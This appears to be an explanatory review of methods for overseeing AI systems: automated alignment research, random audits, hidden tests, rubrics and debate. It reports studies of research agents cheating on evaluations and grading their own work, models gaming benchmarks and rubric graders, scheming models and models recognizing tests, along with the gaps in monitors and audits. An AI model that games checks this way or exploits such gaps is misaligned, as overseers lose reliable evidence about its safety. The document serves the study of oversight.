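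The check that Chen and colleagues used would have been more sensitive if it had compared the answers to each prompt before and after training, which is possible because the prompts are the same. Suppose 30 prompts go from pass to fail and 10 go from fail to pass, a net drop of 10 points. If training had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. A method with this result would probably still pass their check.

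### The argument from undetected errors

Both studies gave the agents problems that a program could score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much alignment research cannot be scored this way, and that automating it could convince people that a dangerous model is safe. They assume that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

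Their argument starts from the premise that the research has to deliver an overall assessment of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is favorable, developers deploy that model and use it to help assess its successor. An error at one stage can therefore affect every later stage.

This assessment involves *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can't fully specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but they reliably recognize one. Judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more capable model in real use is much harder. Researchers can't settle the question by giving the more capable model a chance to cause a catastrophe, so they must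 rely on proxies such as honesty tests and decide how much weight to give the results.

Training agents on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss, much as RLHF leaves flaws that raters overlook. Suppose a batch of research reports contains 10 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain. Reviewers used to find 10 errors per batch and now find 1.8, so the research seems much better, but the number they miss has fallen only from 10 to 8.2.

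In this example the research still improves, so the concentration of errors isn't enough to make automated research worse than human research. Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why automated research might be worse. Agents can produce far more work, and at twice the volume reviewers would miss 16.4 errors instead of 8.2. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model recognize it is being tested. Eventually the agents' arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

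Even correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and researchers give it ten tests that an honest model always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten reduces the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw lets a schemer pass every test, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 9%, and more tests with the same flaw would hardly reduce it. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share more assumptions than a group of human researchers, and some of those assumptions may be hard to spot.

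Scientists usually correct such mistakes through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't depend on this process, because the observation that corrects the mistake might be a catastrophe.

Developers would therefore need agents that do hard-to-supervise tasks well from the start. One approach is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the ability transfers. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might then design good new ones. But developers can't confirm that the ability transferred unless someone can reliably judge the new tests. Another approach is to divide a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Some parts will still require difficult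 judgments, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that properly recombines uncertain, correlated answers.

Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong supervision method that generalized widely might train agents to evaluate fuzzier work. The uneven transfer between mathematics and code suggests that such a method would need testing on each new kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues propose practice problems whose answers someone knows, such as questions that experts can judge but the supervisors can't, or finished research too recent to be in the agent's training data.

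### How far the August results answer the argument

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to automate work on measurable failures first, because researchers can test a fix against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. Their results show that agents can do such work with limited supervision. The gains extended to tests the agents had not optimized for, and a monitor that read the record of each run found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure.

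The study still depended on human judgment. People decided which benchmarks measured a failure properly and how much loss of ability to tolerate. Every method passed the automatic check even though instruction following declined, and someone had to look at all ten results to see the pattern. The experiments with a single benchmark also support the concern about training proxies. Chen and colleagues used other benchmarks for the same failure to discover that the gains did not transfer. They could not have run that comparison for a failure with only one benchmark or none.

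The researchers also acknowledge that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower than a 30-minute training run. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

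A further experiment, closer to the situation Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65% in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples. The released version scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but it is not a held-out result because the agent had been optimizing for that audit.

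### Cheating when agents control the evaluation

In the August study, a separate program did the scoring. Researchers often design their own evaluations, and an agent that does the same has more opportunities to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 tasks, with instructions that neither encouraged nor forbade cheating. Eighteen of the tasks required the agent to build something specific, such as a faster program. The other 20 covered more of the research process and let the agent make claims that its code might not fully support.

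Agents cheated in 2.9% of attempts at the specific tasks and 30.5% of attempts at the broader ones. Every model cheated on at least three tasks. In one task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and then graded itself. The type of task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the choice of model, so switching to a better-behaved model might help less than changing who controls the evaluation.

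In the runs where Huang and colleagues could identify when the cheating began, it typically started about 71% of the way through. In about half of these cases, the agent cheated after coming across something such as exposed test labels or a lenient scoring rule. A reviewer who looked only at the early part of a run would have missed many of these cases.

The rate for specific tasks is close to the 2.4% in the August study, although the two studies defined and detected cheating differently. The higher rate, for broader tasks, is more relevant to the research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, which includes designing tests and interpreting their results. It may overstate the problem for a careful laboratory because those tasks had deliberately loose graders. But loose graders are common in research because precise ones are often unavailable.

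### Outside review of a safety assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an overall assessment of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each of these grounds alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. The report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, test results for both current and earlier models could look too favorable for the same reason.

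In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

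The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning implies that the low estimate could stop being valid as models become more capable, even if the alignment tests keep giving good results.

Better scores on those tests would not necessarily resolve the doubt. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An automated researcher that optimizes the same benchmarks would make this harder to tell, unless the developer withholds other tests from it.

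Limited capability may not be reassuring for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access to non-public information, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

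## Random audits, hidden tests and wider checks

A developer can estimate how often unchecked outputs fail by checking a random sample of them. Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs. A program can easily check 1,000 of them, and 10 of those, or 1%, fail. If nobody checks the other 9,000, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if none of them fail, to 90.1%, if all of them do.

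Suppose people audit a random 100 of the 9,000 hard outputs and find 8 failures. Each audited output represents 90, so the estimate is 8 × 90 = 720 failures among the hard outputs. Adding the 10 failures among the easy outputs gives 730, which is 7.3% of all outputs rather than 1%.

### Why chance has to choose

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the underlying problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). If a judge denies a defendant bail, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges release the people they trust, partly for reasons that aren't recorded.

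*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a lender considering an AI system for loan decisions. When the system would reject an applicant whom a loan officer approved, the repayment records show which decision was right. When the system would approve an applicant whom the officer rejected, there is no repayment record because the lender made no loan. If this second group makes up 15% of applicants, the share of applicants who would default under the AI system is uncertain by 15 percentage points. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

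Statisticians can correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every case to have some chance of getting a label, which is rarely true when people choose which cases to label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers only by also assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded information. A random audit meets both conditions by design, since every hard output has the same 1 in 90 chance of selection.

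The audit still leaves sampling error. With 8 failures in 100 hard outputs, the exact 95% confidence interval for their failure rate is about 3.5% to 15%. If the true rate were 3.5%, 8 or more failures would turn up in only 2.5% of such audits, and if it were 15%, 8 or fewer would turn up about as rarely. This interval puts the overall failure rate between 3.3% and 13.7%, so even the low end is more than three times the rate among the easy outputs.

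A larger sample would narrow this interval, but it would not help with outputs that the auditors can't judge. If they could not judge 20 of the 100, the failure rate in the sample could be anything from 8% to 28%. Leaving those 20 out would bring back the selection that the audit was meant to remove. If the auditors judged every output but overlooked half the failures, the true rate among the hard outputs would be about 16%, and the audit would not reveal this.

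### How rare a failure an audit can find

Suppose an audit of n random outputs finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A clean audit of 100 outputs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

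A developer would need about 3,000 clean checks to show that a model deceives users in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and about 3 million to show that it does so in fewer than one in a million. A model that deceived users in one conversation in a thousand would pass an audit of 100 conversations about 90% of the time. Auditors can find rare failures faster if a monitor flags suspicious outputs and they sample those more heavily. They then have to give each flagged output less weight when estimating the failure rate, and keep sampling some unflagged outputs in case the monitor misses a whole type of failure.

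If auditors sample outputs from real use, the model gets no cue that they are checking. But their estimate applies only to the version of the model and the requests they sampled, so it may be wrong after the model is updated or people start using it differently.

### Tests the developer can't predict

An audit measures a model that already exists, whereas a hidden test can influence what a developer trains for. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a procedure for choosing test tasks. The developer then trains the model with the highest expected score. Finally, the evaluator uses the procedure to select the tasks and publishes the result. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society but has tests for only some of them. The developer may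 know of tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the score depends only on those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set, there could be a task outside it that makes the developer's best choice the wrong one for society. Their proof takes a model that doesn't get the top score and adds an untested task at which it is far better than the others. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that every published test does harm. Training for the tested tasks could also improve performance on other tasks, as in the multitask model.

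For example, suppose four abilities matter equally and a test of each returns its level. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 1, so improving one ability eventually costs another. The evaluator has tests for only two of them. The developer's best choice depends on what it expects:

| What the developer expects | Two abilities with tests | Two abilities without tests | Average of all four |
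|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of the first two | 0.71 each | 0 each | 0.35 |
| One hidden task, all four abilities equally likely | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| One hidden task, 40% likely for each of the first two and 10% for each of the others | 0.69 each | 0.17 each | 0.43 |

In the last two rows, the developer doesn't know which tests exist, so it trains abilities that the evaluator cannot test. This effect disappears if the developer finds out or correctly guesses which tests exist.

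Truong and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much society can lose when the evaluator draws a single random task. The loss is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's expectations and society's priorities. B is the largest difference the choice of model can make on any task, and the distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the developer's distribution match society's. In the table's last row, the distance is 0.3 and B is 1, so the limit is 1.2, while the actual loss is 0.07. The loss can never exceed B, so the limit is informative only for distances below 0.25. The limit does show that a developer whose expectations match society's priorities has no reason to specialize.

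Tests can't cover tasks that neither the evaluator nor the developer has thought of. If such tasks make up 10% of what matters to society, the distance is at least 0.1 however the evaluator draws its tests, because the developer can't prepare for a task it has never imagined. Some gaps are easier to close because people have already named the missing ability. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmarks with the risks covered by EU rules on AI and found no benchmark questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research and development.

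### How hidden tests lose their effect

A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by about k, but if the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, the developer also learns more about what the evaluator tends to test. Suppose there are N possible tasks and the developer starts with expectations that match society's priorities. In the model of Truong and colleagues, the weight it gives to the tests it has seen after t rounds is

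kt / (kt + N).

With 400 possible tasks and 10 tests per round, this weight is 20% after 10 rounds and 50% after 40, so the developer gradually returns to training for the tasks the evaluator happens to have.

The evaluator can slow this down by finding and filling gaps in its tests, for instance through user complaints. If it replaces a tenth of its test distribution each round, old observations become outdated, so the developer never has more than about 100 useful ones and the weight stays at or below 20%. Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, in which the evaluator's tests covered only four of eight skills. Without corrections, the loss to society kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tests per round. The loss peaked and then fell when the evaluator made corrections.

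Few evaluators update that quickly. HELM, a well-known collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test, although *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that evaluators can publish their procedures without exposing the questions. Keeping the questions secret doesn't necessarily hide the type of task, either. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that training tasks may closely resemble held-out ones, and that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimize.

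A hidden test can also mislead users if it measures something slightly different from its public description. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and customers with different needs. When the benchmarks switched from public to private tests, the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on ten benchmarks but widened on three. One of the three, a clinical reasoning benchmark, mainly required medical knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated developers were stronger. Scores therefore rose although the models were no better for patients. When the hidden tests gave each skill the same weight as the public ones, this consistent pattern disappeared.

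The simulation does not test the incentive effect that Truong and colleagues describe. In the version with rule-based developers, the developers could not see which benchmarks were private, and more than 90% of the change came from the scoring rather than from what they trained. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

### Checklists for open-ended answers

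Audits and hidden tests only help if someone can judge the outputs they select. Another approach is to widen the range of outputs a checker can judge. A *rubric* does this by turning a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, into a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

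In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak grader with a strong one, using three frontier models as a reference panel. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met on medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Common grading mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

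The better grader did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

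Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Rubrics therefore favor qualities that someone can list in advance. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help. The judges were also language models, though they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as much as experts agreed with each other.

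*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a further problem with adding up points for separate criteria. Suppose telling a patient to go to the hospital is worth 5 points and six minor details are worth 1 each. An answer that gives all six details but doesn't tell the patient to go to the hospital gets 6 of 11 points, while one that gives only that advice gets 5. Requiring an answer to meet certain criteria together can prevent this.

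*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy similar to a random test. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), it leaves out a random subset of criteria at every training step, so the model never optimizes the same rubric twice. This may make a particular grader's habits harder to exploit, but it can't make up for a criterion missing from the full rubric. A developer facing a hidden test may imagine and prepare for tasks that never appear, whereas a training algorithm responds only to the rewards it computes. An error that no criterion covers never changes those rewards.

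### Using a reference answer instead of a grader

Some training data contain good answers that no program can recognize when they are written differently. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, estimated that an automatic grader could not verify at least 40% of the examples in a set of about 22,000 mathematics problems. Their method, JEPO, trains on these examples without grading the model's own answer. The model writes out its reasoning, and the algorithm calculates how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. An attempt gets a positive advantage if its reasoning makes the reference answer more probable than the other attempts do. The algorithm also trains the model directly to give the reference answer.

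The algorithm averages the probabilities from several attempts before taking the logarithm. If one attempt gives the reference a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.02, the logarithm of their average is −1.35, while the average of their logarithms is −2.30. Averaging first keeps one poor attempt from dominating the result, and it worked better in practice.

On test problems that the automatic grader could not verify, a 70-billion-parameter model improved faster with JEPO than with ordinary RLVR and ended slightly better, as judged mainly by another language model. The RLVR model also improved on these problems, although it had learned only from answers the grader could verify, so its training had a beneficial spillover, at least between two kinds of mathematics problem.

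Tang and colleagues also trained models on whole proofs. JEPO made the reference proofs in the test set more probable than plain imitation did, but nobody checked whether the proofs the models wrote were correct. JEPO also favors questions that already have an answer, and responses that resemble that answer. A valid proof that takes a different approach can make the reference proof less probable and so earn a lower reward. Many safety questions, such as how to respond to a user in distress, have many good answers and no obvious reference.

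### Splitting a hard judgment

When a judgment is too large for one person, developers can try to divide it. In *decomposition*, people judge the parts separately and combine their verdicts. In *debate*, one AI system supports its conclusion with a few smaller claims, and an opposing system attacks the one most likely to be false. The first system then has to support that claim in the same way. If every claim rests on three others, five rounds lead to one of 243 possible claims, and a human judge has to decide only that one. Debate depends on the opponent finding the flaw and on the flaw being where a person can recognize it.

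According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, it is an open question how often the parts are easier to judge than the whole in alignment research. The paper gives no experimental results for either method.

In a deductive argument, the conclusion holds if every step does, but combining parts that are only probable is harder. Suppose a conclusion requires ten findings, each 95% likely to be correct. The chance that all ten are correct is about 60% if their errors are independent, 95% if they are always wrong together, and 50% if no two are ever wrong at once. A developer who judged each finding's probability perfectly still wouldn't know which case applies. Decomposition therefore favors questions whose parts people can judge separately, and mistakes about how the parts are related can go unchecked.

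### Estimates, incentives and coverage

The methods repair different things:

| Method | What it improves | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Estimates of how often unchecked outputs fail | Very rare failures and those auditors can't recognize |
| Hidden random tests | The developer's incentive to train broadly | Tasks the developer doesn't expect |
| Rubrics | Coverage of open-ended answers | Faults that no criterion mentions |
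| JEPO | Coverage of questions with a reference answer | Good answers unlike the reference |
| Debate and decomposition | Coverage of judgments too large for one person | Errors in how the parts combine |

An audit large enough to give a useful estimate may still provide little incentive to do good work. In the opening example, each hard output has a 1 in 90 chance of selection, so only a penalty worth more than 90 hours would deter a contractor who saves an hour by doing one badly. In training, a developer could multiply the grade of each audited output by 90. The reward would then be right on average but very noisy, because the other 89 in every 90 outputs would provide no signal.

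Combining methods can make up for some of these weaknesses. Doctors who audited a random sample of answers from the rubric-trained medical model, without looking at the rubric, might have noticed the fall in factual correctness. The developer could then add criteria for the errors the doctors found and train again. Those errors would no longer be a held-out test, so the doctors would need a fresh random sample to check whether the new criteria had improved the answers or only replaced the old errors with different ones.
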